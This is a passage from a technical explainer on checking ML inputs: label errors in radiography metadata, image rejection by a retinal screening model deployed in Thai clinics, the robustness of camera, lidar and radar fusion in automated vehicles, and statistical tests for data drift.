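| *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* | 297,846 X-rays at one hospital, 91,490 at another | Body part | Not counted separately | 3.9% and 12.8% |
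| Li and colleagues | 2,486,502 chest X-rays | View | Not given | 1.87% were side views tagged as frontal |
| *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* | 22,274 chest X-rays | View | 43.5% | 2.9% of the rest were side views described as frontal |

The error rates at the two hospitals in the third row differ by a factor of three, even though the same study reviewed both. A hospital therefore can't safely rely on an error rate measured elsewhere and has to check a sample of its own images.

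In the Georgetown audit, missing tags are much more common than wrong ones and easier to find. The 15% figure probably underestimates the problem there, because it counts an examination only if every image lacked the tag. Filice and Frantz estimate that up to half of the department's roughly 500,000 yearly X-rays lack a proper side tag. Software that looks for a patient's earlier X-rays often uses this tag, so without it, a radiologist reading an X-ray of the left knee may see no earlier image, or one of the right knee.

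Software that sharpens local contrast had also altered about 16% of the Emory images, and nothing in the metadata distinguished them from ordinary images. Li and colleagues found them by looking for pairs of nearly identical images within a study and measuring the noise in each. They assumed the noisier image was the processed one, because this kind of processing amplifies noise.

### Using the picture as the second source

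Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University built two checkers for the study with the two hospitals, including the body-region classifier described earlier. Software can compare the checkers' predictions with the tags.

The body-part checker learned from the first hospital's images, using labels that the radiologists had corrected. It was right on 98.5% of the 91,490 X-rays from the second hospital and on 98.6% of 40,005 arm and hand X-rays from a public collection. It also separates chest X-rays that show both lungs in full from those that cut off part of a lung, a distinction that the body-part tag "chest" does not record.

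The second checker predicts the view and rotation of chest X-rays. The researchers trained it on public collections from Stanford and a Spanish hospital, rotating the images at random so that a quarter were upright, a quarter upside down and the rest on their left or right side. It identified the view correctly in 98.5% of 87,510 images from the first Osaka hospital. The paper reports its accuracy on rotation as over 99.9% in the results section but 99.3% in the discussion. Osaka Metropolitan University's press release, *Automatic label checking* (2025), uses the lower figure.

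The source of the training labels affects how independent such a checker is. Like a predictor trained on a faulty sensor, a classifier trained on a hospital's uncorrected tags can learn the staff's usual mistakes and then fail to flag them. The Osaka team had radiologists correct the labels. Li and colleagues trained their view classifier on Stanford's images, so it could not have learned mistakes specific to Emory.

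For the side of the body, the picture is less independent of the tag than it appears. The Georgetown classifier seems to work mainly by finding the lead letter in the picture, so it compares the tag with that letter rather than with the patient's anatomy. A radiographer who confuses two requests may X-ray a right knee believing it to be the left, place an L beside it, and enter "left" in the computer. The check would miss this error because the tag and the letter agree, though it can catch a slip made in only one of the two steps.

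A body-part check does not have this weakness, because a radiographer cannot make a hand look like a chest by labelling it.

Filice and Frantz combined two models to fill in missing side tags automatically. The software uses the side predicted for the majority of images in an examination, and leaves the tag alone if there is no majority. In a test on 100 examinations, it was right on 99 and left the other unchanged. The hospital's staff had mislabelled seven of 1,483 examinations, or about 0.5%, and Filice and Frantz describe the software as arguably better than people. The test is too small to show this, because even with no errors in 100 examinations, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

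### When the tag and the classifier disagree

When a classifier with 98.5% accuracy disagrees with a hand-entered tag, whether to trust the classifier depends on how often such tags are wrong. In a sample of 10,000 chest X-rays from the first Osaka hospital, where the radiologists corrected 3.3% of view tags, about 330 tags would be wrong. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the tag's, it would classify about 325 of these images correctly and misclassify about 145 of the 9,670 correctly tagged images. The tag would therefore be wrong in about 70% of the roughly 470 disagreements.

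The same calculation gives very different answers for other tags:

| Tag | Tags that are wrong | Classifier's error rate | Disagreements in which the tag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part, second Osaka hospital | 12.8% | 1.5% | 91% |
| View, first Osaka hospital | 3.3% | 1.5% | 69% |
| Side, Georgetown | 0.5% | 1% (assumed) | 33% |

Letting the classifier overwrite the tag would remove most of the errors in the first case, but in the last it would create about twice as many errors as it fixed. Asking a person is safer in all three cases, and takes little effort if the question comes early. The Osaka researchers suggest that staff review images that trigger a warning. Filice and Frantz would alert the radiographer before a radiologist reads the image, and accept some false alarms at that stage. They set a much stricter standard for correcting an old archive, where nobody will look at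 each change.

The classifier also makes more errors on some patients than on others. The heart looks larger in a front-to-back image, where the X-rays enter through the chest, than in a back-to-front one, because it is farther from the detector. The Osaka view checker sometimes mistook a back-to-front image for a front-to-back one when the patient had a noticeably large heart. If software changed the tag to match, a doctor might attribute the heart's size to the view and miss a real enlargement. The checker also mistook some back-to-front images for side views when the patient's spine was markedly curved. The average accuracy of 98.5% may therefore overstate how well the check works for patients with abnormalities like these.

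Some facts about a scan are hard to recover from its pixels, and for facts that the machine records about itself, the DICOM tag is usually the better source. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* describes a collection of scans from Scotland's health service. Human annotators looked at about 700 series of images and could not identify the type of scan sequence in 12.0% of them, or tell whether the patient had received a contrast agent in 14.7%. The researchers relied on the DICOM tag to separate CT from MRI. When annotators got the machine type wrong, it was because the series had only one slice or showed no brain.

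Software sold to standardise labels can also be wrong. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* reports that one product named the body part correctly in 36 of the 41 head CT examinations it labelled (88%) and in all 67 of the facial-bone examinations it labelled. The samples are small, but a hospital that replaced good tags with this tool's labels could end up with more errors.

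For research, keeping only the images on which both sources agree is often enough. *Standardizing DICOM annotation* tested this by searching 20,000 images for breast X-rays. The tags and a classifier each made two or three mistakes, on different images. Requiring both to agree produced 165 images, all correct, and missed about 1% of the breast X-rays. Researchers can do without a few images, but in a clinic each missed image belongs to a patient who still needs a result.

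### Matching an image to the patient's earlier ones

The pixels can also help catch an image filed under the wrong patient, if that patient has an earlier X-ray to compare. The shapes of the ribs, collarbones and spine differ between people and change slowly in adults, and old fractures and implants are even more distinctive.

A matching program turns each image into a list of numbers. Its developers train it on pairs of images so that the lists are closer for two images of the same person than for images of different people. When a new image arrives, the program measures the distance between its list and that of an earlier image filed under the same patient number. A large distance suggests that one of the images belongs to someone else.

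Comparing a new X-ray with an earlier one filed under the same patient number can reveal that the number is wrong, because the two images would show different people's bones. A blood test fetched under that number would not reveal the error. The comparison is impossible for a new patient, who has no earlier image. It can also raise an alarm when the new image is correctly filed, because the patient has had surgery, a child has grown or the earlier image was misfiled.

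False alarms will probably be the main difficulty. If 1 image in 2,000 is under the wrong name, and the program catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 21 false alarms for every correct one. A hospital might accept that if staff can settle each alarm by glancing at two pictures side by side, but probably not if they have to call the patient back.

### What an altered image does to a model

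A model can give a badly wrong answer even when an image shows the right body part of the right patient. One experiment tested a model from the company 16Bit that had won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The model estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and doctors use bone age to look for growth disorders.

Researchers at the University of Maryland altered test images in ways that resemble differences between clinics, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022). They rotated and flipped the images, changed the brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted light and dark, and added side markers. They used 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from a collection new to the model.

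On unaltered images, the model did about equally well on both collections, so it would have appeared ready for use in a standard test on outside data. Turning the images upside down lowered its average estimate from 135.2 months to 97.8, a difference of more than three years, and raised its average error from 6.9 months to 45.2. Every other kind of alteration except adding a side marker also increased the errors significantly.

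A representative of 16Bit asked how often such images occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the study, agreed that some of the alterations were extreme, but said rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon and milder changes also affected diagnoses. A rotation checker could catch the upside-down hand before it reached the model. Brightness and contrast are harder to check because they vary continuously, and the Emory audit suggests the metadata may not record changes to them.

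### The eye clinics in Thailand

A hospital that responds to these problems by refusing every doubtful image can create new ones. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on clinics in Thailand where a Google model refused many images. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using the model to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

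Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give one in under ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy.

Its designers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work and travelling a long way. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some lost time trying to retake or edit it. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness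 AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, which made further attempts slow too. One nurse said that a clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses also discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could require extra travel, time and money. A count of refused images would not include patients who stayed out as a result.

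The researchers reduced the harm from refused photographs without requiring the model to accept worse images. Beede, the lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that eye specialists began to review these photographs alongside the patient's medical records, replacing the automatic referral. A specialist could often be expected to get some information from a photograph that the model could not use, and only patients who needed an appointment would have to travel.

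Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that Google should have done this kind of research before putting the system into clinics, since nurses and patients could have warned of the problems. The criticism is fair, because the poor lighting and the nurses' workload were visible before the model arrived. But the field study also made the refusals known outside the clinics, and a report of the model's accuracy on usable images would have left them out.

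### How many images other systems refuse

Human experts also find some eye photographs unusable. *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019) describes a French screening network that collected more than 760,000 images. Ophthalmologists there could not grade 9.8% of images on average. The model in the Thai clinics rejected images at about twice that rate, but the photographs were probably worse, so it may not have been twice as strict as a person.

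A larger trial of the Thai screening, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The paper reports that 31.5% of patients got a referral, but this figure combines patients with disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose images the system could not grade. A clinic planning its staffing would need a separate figure for patients whose images could not be graded.

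Rejection rates per image and per patient can also differ considerably. *Automatic detection of 39 fundus diseases and conditions in retinal photographs* describes a trial at seven Chinese hospitals and health centres, in which the software rejected 1,362 of 7,529 images as blurred. That is 18% of the images but only 9% of the patients, because the blurred images tended to come from the same people.

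Many refusals are avoidable if the check runs while the patient is still at the camera. In *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, software assessed each photograph of 1,294 people aged over 65 as soon as staff took it. It flagged 1,487 of 5,176 first attempts, or 28.7%. Staff retook each flagged photograph only once, because the flash narrows the pupil and would have made further attempts less useful. Of the new photographs, 1,065 were good enough, which left 422 unusable images, or about 8% of the total, close to the French rate. Among the retaken photographs, the share of mild retinopathy cases the system detected rose from 78.5% to 87.6%.

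Jennifer Lim of the University of Illinois Chicago, commenting in The Hospitalist on a screening programme at Temple University, said that photographers in primary care need continued monitoring as well as initial training to avoid unusable images. She called the problem "fixable".

Figures for other kinds of imaging are scarcer. The standardising tool that performed poorly on head CT scans gave no body-part label to 6 of 73 facial-bone examinations, or 8%. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* describes a hospital pipeline that handled 151,090 studies in about 26 days and completed around 96% of them. Most failures were faulty transfers, which the software detected by comparing the number of images listed in the archive with the number that arrived. This check is useful because a study missing a few slices can otherwise look complete. These figures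 come from research systems and small tests, though, and hospitals rarely publish how often the models they have bought return no result.

Patients whose images are refused may also be more likely to be ill. *Deep learning from "passive feeding" to "selective eating" of real-world data* reports signs of fluid leakage or fatty deposits in the retina in 24.6% of poor-quality images from one Chinese eye centre, compared with 7.2% of good ones. The paper says an AI diagnostic system detected at least some of these signs, so false alarms on blurred images may account for part of the gap. But a real difference is plausible, because cataracts cloud the photograph and are most common in older people, who also have more retinal disease. A clinic that excludes refused images when it calculates a model's accuracy may be leaving out many of the patients who most need an examination.

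## Experiments on combining sensors in automated vehicles

An automated vehicle has several sensors pointed at the same road, whereas a hospital often has only one image of a body part. Researchers can therefore remove one of the vehicle's sensors or corrupt its data, then measure how well the software still detects objects.

A camera records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and also measures an object's speed from the change in their frequency.

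*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensors, also describes the weaknesses of each type of sensor. Cameras do poorly in low light. Radar works in fog and rain, but its resolution is low. Lidar measures distance precisely, but an attacker can add false points with a laser. Lidar also returns fewer points at longer distances, and fog or heavy rain reduces the number further.

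| Fact | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a traffic light | Yes | No | No |
| Distance to the car ahead | Estimated | Measured | Measured |
| Speed of the car ahead | Estimated from several images | Usually estimated from several scans | Measured |
| Whether something blocks the lane | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with little detail |

Two sensors are replaceable for a given fact if either can supply it, and complementary if each supplies facts that the other cannot. Only replaceable sensors allow a full cross-check. Lidar and radar can reveal that a camera has missed a parked lorry, but not that it has mistaken a red light for a green one.

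Lidar and cameras can substitute for each other less often than one might expect, even for simply detecting whether an object is present. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The scenes contained 187,544 labelled objects.

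| Distance | Both detected it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |

The two detectors tended to miss the same objects. The camera detector missed 78% of the objects that the lidar detector missed, compared with 37% of those the lidar detector found. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 21% of all objects instead of 31%. Distance explains only part of this overlap, since even within 10 metres both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. Small or partly hidden objects are probably hard for both to detect.

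The percentages depend on the detectors, and a slightly misplaced detection could count as a miss. The study also didn't count false detections. But some of the pattern held across several detectors and two other datasets. For example, pedestrians were always more likely than cars to be visible only to the camera.

### Three ways to combine sensors

The first method merges the sensor data inside one neural network. The network turns each sensor's data into lists of numbers called features, often arranged on a map of the area seen from above, and detects objects from the combined features. This method can use faint evidence, such as a few lidar points that coincide with a blurred shape in the image. However, it outputs a single list of objects, so an engineer cannot tell from the output whether the sensors agreed. Cao, Jaber and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the learned weights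 before deployment to find out where the network relies on which sensor.

Another option is to give each sensor its own detector and merge the detectors' lists of objects. A disagreement then shows up as an object on one list with no match on the other. Engineers can also write the merging rules by hand, which makes them easier to inspect. But each detector may discard faint evidence before the lists are merged.

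The third design keeps the channels separate until the decision, so one can veto another. For instance, a radar-based emergency brake can stop a car even when the main system reports a clear road. Disagreements are easiest to see in this design because they change what the car does.

In the nuScenes experiment, a car that reacted to an object if either detector reported it would miss 31% of objects, while a car that required both would miss 62%. But the first car would also react to every false detection from either sensor, while the second would ignore most of them.

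In *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues built a prototype that separately monitors a camera, a radar and three short-range depth sensors standing in for lidar. When the middle depth sensor stopped sending data, a time-out caught the failure and the other two widened their view at a lower resolution, which made a pedestrian who had vanished from the depth data visible again. The prototype also used the camera and other sensors to recognise when sunlight was spoiling the depth readings, and excluded the unreliable part of their range. The paper reports no error rates for these demonstrations, and a time-out would not catch a frozen sensor that keeps sending the same reading.

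### A plausibility check for object lists

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a check for roadside sensors that send lists of detected objects to automated vehicles. For each object and each sensor, the software divides a weight of 1 among three possibilities: the object exists, it does not exist, or the sensor's data do not show which.

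The division depends on two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, a, measures whether the sensor could have detected the object. It is the product of three factors: how reliable the sensor usually is, whether the object is within its field of view, and whether its line of sight is clear of other objects.

The second number, b, measures whether the object behaves like a real one. It is also a product of three factors:

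- how consistently the sensor has tracked the object, from 0.9 for a new track to 0.99 for one that has just been confirmed
- whether the object is on the road (an object 3.5 metres off it, about one lane's width, scores 0.37)
- whether its size, height above the road and speed are physically reasonable, with limits such as 25 metres long and 80 metres per second

The weights are then:

exists = a × b

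does not exist = a × (1 − b)

cannot tell = 1 − a

If a sensor with a clear view reports nothing, b is 0 and its evidence counts against the object being there. If something blocks its view, a is 0 and the sensor has no effect on the result.

Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.99 for one sensor. Its weights are 0.891 for "exists", 0.009 for "does not exist" and 0.1 for "cannot tell". A second sensor has a clear view but reports nothing, so its weights are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The software multiplies each weight from the first sensor by each weight from the second and discards the products where the sensors contradict each other, which total 0.891 × 0.9 = 0.802. Of the remaining 0.198, 0.089 supports the object, 0.099 counts against it and 0.010 is undecided. The software splits the undecided part equally and rescales the totals to sum to 1, which gives a probability of about 0.48 that the object exists.

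With the first sensor alone, the probability would be 0.94. If the second sensor reported the object with the same weights as the first, the probability would be 0.99. The second figure is correct only if the sensors err independently, so it would be too high if both used the same flawed detector.

After merging the lists, the software makes two further checks. It does not let the probability rise when no sensor has a new observation of the object. It also marks an object as uncertain if it is less than 2 metres in both length and width but moving faster than 20 metres per second, because a pedestrian or cyclist cannot go that fast.

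To find faulty sensors, Geissler and colleagues tracked how often each one missed objects that others reported, how often it reported objects it should not have been able to detect, and where the average probability of existence fell. They tested three faults in simulation:

| Simulated fault | Main effect |
|---|---|
| One of 12 motorway radars turned by a few degrees | That radar missed more objects |
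| One radar accepted new objects on too little evidence | Its neighbours appeared to miss more objects |
| Mud on one of two lidars at a junction | That lidar missed more objects |

In the second case, the miss count alone would make the working radars look faulty. The pattern of misses still indicated which radar was faulty, because two neighbours failed to confirm its reports. The junction had only one other lidar. If that lidar had reported objects that weren't there, the first would also have appeared to miss more, so the miss count alone could not show which of the two was faulty.

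The team diagnosed a fault when a measure's 95% confidence interval did not overlap the interval for normal operation. They showed that the three faults produced visible changes, but did not report what share of faults the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Removing, degrading and misaligning a sensor

Most experiments on fused detectors report mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is averaged over object types. It is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

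Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested a widely used network that merges camera and lidar features. The network scored 68.5 on clean nuScenes data. Blurring parts of the images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens lowered the score to 65.7, while removing 90% of the lidar points instead lowered it to 50.1.

| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone | Lidar with clean cameras |
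|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The cameras add only about 4 points when the lidar works but 16 when it has lost 90% of its data. A test on clean data alone would therefore greatly understate their value as a backup.

Real weather may do more damage than Kumar and colleagues found, because fog affects cameras and lidar together, whereas they degraded one sensor at a time. They also removed lidar points at random, although fog mostly removes distant ones. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses a more realistic simulation, in which fog alters the images and thins the lidar points according to their distance.

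A network can keep working after losing a sensor completely if it was trained for that loss. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly withheld a sensor's data during training, and its detector kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

Networks that combine cameras and radar depend more on the cameras. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks on nuScenes, including two object detectors. Heavily blurring the front camera's images cut both detectors' mAP by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by about 3%.

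The 25% figure may understate the damage from blurring. The scores levelled off at almost the same value for most kinds of blur, probably because the car's other five cameras were still working. But a car driving forward depends heavily on the camera that Zhou and colleagues blurred.

These detectors tolerate bad radar data partly because they make little use of radar. According to Zhou and colleagues, such networks commonly use the camera to propose objects and then discard radar points that match none of them. This removes many false points, but it also removes true ones from a car that the camera missed. The radar can then refine the position of an object the camera has found, but it cannot reveal one the camera missed.

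A sensor that works perfectly can also point in a slightly different direction from the one set in the software. A 1-degree error shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away sideways by about 0.9 metres, enough to put a pedestrian's lidar points beside the pedestrian in the camera image. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tests a module meant to detect and correct this drift. The module makes a correction only when its confidence is high enough, since a wrong correction would create a new misalignment.

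### Why a network can depend on one sensor

Training favours whichever sensor is more accurate on the training data. Suppose a program estimates the distance to a car by averaging a camera estimate with a typical error of 2 metres and a lidar reading with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the lidar four-fifths of the weight. If the lidar later reads 10 metres too far, the combined estimate is 8 metres too far, even though the camera is right.

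A residual test would flag a disagreement this large. A network can learn to do the same, but is unlikely to if both sensors always worked during training. Withholding sensors at random during training exposes the network to missing data. *SARFusion* (2026) goes further and selects camera, lidar or combined features for each object, depending on the scene.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that networks combining two sensors usually resisted attacks on one of them better than single-sensor networks did. But training a combined network to resist attacks on one sensor made it more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training it against attacks on both sensors reduced this problem but did not make the network much more robust overall.

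Cao, Jaber and colleagues tried to make the weighting of sensors visible by mapping how reliable each sensor had been at different distances, directions and densities of lidar points. Engineers can inspect this map before the car goes on the road. Adding it to four existing networks raised mAP by up to 1.3 points, but the network that already adapted its weights most gained only 0.1, which was not statistically significant. The map contains no information about light or the state of the lens, so it would not show that a camera was dirty.

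### One object that misleads both sensors

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single specially shaped object can mislead a camera and a lidar at the same time. An object's shape affects both the image and the lidar points, so it can cause errors in both sensors even though they are quite different. Many researchers have assumed that an attacker cannot mislead all of a vehicle's sensors at once, and have therefore recommended combining sensors as a defence against attacks.

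In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software crashed in all 100 runs with an altered traffic cone and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary one. In a test using a small physical model with a real camera and lidar, the detectors for both sensors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one detector found the ordinary cone at 19 of the 20.

In the simulated crashes, neither detector reported the cone in any frame, so their two lists never disagreed about it and no rule for comparing them could have helped.

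The experiment had limits. The team assumed that the attacker knew the software in detail, and they did not test a full-size moving car with both sensors. They also tested only systems that merge object lists using hand-written rules, so the results may differ for networks that merge features.

The best defence the researchers tried, smoothing the input data, reduced the attack's success rate to 66%. They suggested adding radar or sensors with different viewpoints, but expected this to make attacks harder, not impossible. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used one object to attack cameras, lidar and radar at the same time.

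Later defences are also limited. *COMMIT* (2024) offers mathematical guarantees that a detector will keep working under certain changes, such as rotation. Fused detectors did 53% better than single-sensor ones for rotation, but a guarantee about rotation does not cover an object with a specially designed shape. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) still reports realistic objects that mislead fused detectors. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies they reviewed examined attacks on fused systems, and that defences based on consistency between sensors were missing. Studies often recommended adding sensors without testing whether this would stop the attack.

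### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's FSD uses only cameras to sense the road, while Waymo and Baidu combine several kinds of sensor. One argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight and roads are designed for human drivers. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can fit them to every car and collect more training data.

Another argument is that extra sensors cause errors of their own. Suppose the radar detects a metal bridge above the road and the software classifies it as an obstacle, while the cameras show a clear lane. If the software follows the radar, the car brakes for no reason and the car behind may hit it. If it always follows the cameras, the radar adds cost without improving safety.

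This is a good argument against braking hard whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, but a weaker one against using a second sensor at all. Removing the radar would prevent the false alarm at the bridge, but it would also remove the warning when the cameras miss a real obstacle. When the sensors disagree, software can also slow the car slightly while it collects more readings, or check a map for a bridge, instead of braking hard.

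In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, adding a second sensor improved the score even when that sensor was damaged. Clean lidar with dirty cameras scored 65.7, compared with 64.7 for lidar alone. Clean cameras with only a tenth of the lidar points scored 50.1, compared with 35.6 for cameras alone. This only partly tests the argument, because blurred images and missing points mostly hide objects, while the bridge creates a false object.

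The false radar points that Zhou and colleagues added are closer to the bridge case. Adding half as many false points as there were original points lowered the two detectors' mAP by about 2% and 7%. The experiment did not test the detectors without radar, so it does not show whether cameras alone would have done better.

The accuracy of cameras alone also depends heavily on the software. Cameras scored 29 points below lidar in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, but the more advanced camera detector that Cao, Jaber and colleagues used scored 55.0, about 10 points below their lidar detector. A company with far more driving data than nuScenes contains might narrow the gap further.

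These experiments measure how much accuracy a particular detector loses when a particular sensor fails. They don't establish which design crashes less often, because mAP does not give extra weight to the objects a car is about to hit, and the experiments did not measure how a car would respond to a missed or falsely detected object. NHTSA's visibility investigation covers only Tesla's camera-based system. Settling the dispute would require crash and false-braking rates for otherwise similar cars with and without the extra sensors, driven in the same conditions.

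## Experiments on detecting data drift

Comparing a camera with a lidar requires two sensors that observe the same scene. A hospital or bank often has only one source for each fact, but it has thousands of earlier inputs. A drift monitor compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set, usually data from a period when the model worked well. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain.

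Comparing a batch of inputs with a reference set can reveal faults that leave each input plausible. Suppose a software update makes "male" the default on a hospital's admission form, and staff often leave it unchanged. Each record still describes a believable patient, but if men make up 52% of the reference set and 80% of this week's records, something has changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the form is faulty or the hospital has opened a urology ward. Like a schema inferred from faulty data, it also misses any fault that was already in the reference set.

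### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, distinguish three kinds of change:

- Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs. For example, a hospital starts to treat more elderly patients.
- Prior probability shift is a change in p(y), how common each outcome is. For example, pneumonia becomes more common in winter.
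- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the chance of an outcome given the inputs. For example, a fever becomes less likely to mean a bacterial infection.

A change in how common an outcome is usually alters the inputs too, since more pneumonia means more X-rays with cloudy lungs. But concept shift may not alter the inputs at all. Suppose 100 patients a week arrive with a fever, and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Then a new virus spreads, and only 5 of the 100 have bacterial sepsis. If the patients' temperatures look the same as before, testing the temperatures can't detect the change. Testing the model's predictions can't either, because the model calculates them from the same inputs, so the change can be detected only from the patients' actual diagnoses.

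*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses simulated data to show that tests of a model's inputs can miss a decline in its performance. The researchers gradually weakened the link between one input and the outcome without changing the distribution of the inputs. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but two common tests of the inputs did not reliably detect the change.

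### How the tests work

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two batches of data on one numerical input at a time. For every value of that input, it computes the share of each batch at or below the value. The result is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of the reference patients and 35% of this month's patients are under 60, and the gap is no larger at any other age, the result is 0.15.

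Whether a gap of 0.15 is too large depends on the number of records. For two batches of n records each, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 1.63 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.23 for batches of 100 and 0.073 for batches of 1,000, so a gap of 0.15 would trigger an alarm only for the larger batches.

The population stability index, which banks often use in credit scoring, divides an input into categories or ranges. For each one, it calculates

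(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

and adds up the results. If a 50/50 split between men and women becomes 60/40, the index is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, which this split would reach at about 72/28.

With a fixed threshold, the index raises more false alarms on smaller batches. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested it on daily batches drawn at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it raised one on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. The test divided each input's values into ten ranges, so a batch of 50 had only about five records in each. At that size, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 0.18, just below the threshold.

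Testing each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose the older patients used to be mostly women and the younger ones mostly men, and this pattern reverses. The overall mix of ages and sexes may stay exactly the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole records. It gives every pair of records a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between them grows, and then calculates

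average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

The result is close to zero if both batches come from the same distribution. To estimate how large the result could be by chance, the software repeatedly pools all the records, splits them at random into two batches and recalculates the result.

Images are harder to compare because each one has thousands of pixels. One solution is to run both batches through the model already in use and test whether its output scores differ. A chest X-ray model with 14 outputs reduces each image to 14 numbers, which describe features the model has learned to use.

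### Many tests, many false alarms

Testing many inputs separately causes the same problem with false alarms that Meta's engineers had. If 500 inputs are each tested daily at the 1% level, the tests produce about five false alarms a day.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 records in each batch, this raises the gap needed to trigger a KS alarm from 0.073 to about 0.107, so a shift of 9 percentage points in the share of patients under 60 would no longer trigger one.

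This correction covers the 500 tests of one day, but a monitor may run for years. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor designed to limit false alarms however long it runs. It tracks whether a model's predicted probabilities match what happens, so it needs the true outcomes.

### Which method detects changes soonest

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting data drift on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered images by adding noise, by rotating, shifting and enlarging them, and by making small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They also removed images of one class. They applied these changes to 10%, 50% or 100% of the affected images, and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 images to examine.

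| What the method tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The classifier's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's final answers only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Whether a new classifier could tell the batches apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The percentages are the share of changes detected. Testing the classifier's scores worked best overall, which is convenient because anyone who runs a classifier already has them. Part of the advantage probably comes from running fewer tests. A digit image has 784 pixels but only ten scores, so the Bonferroni correction is much milder for the scores.

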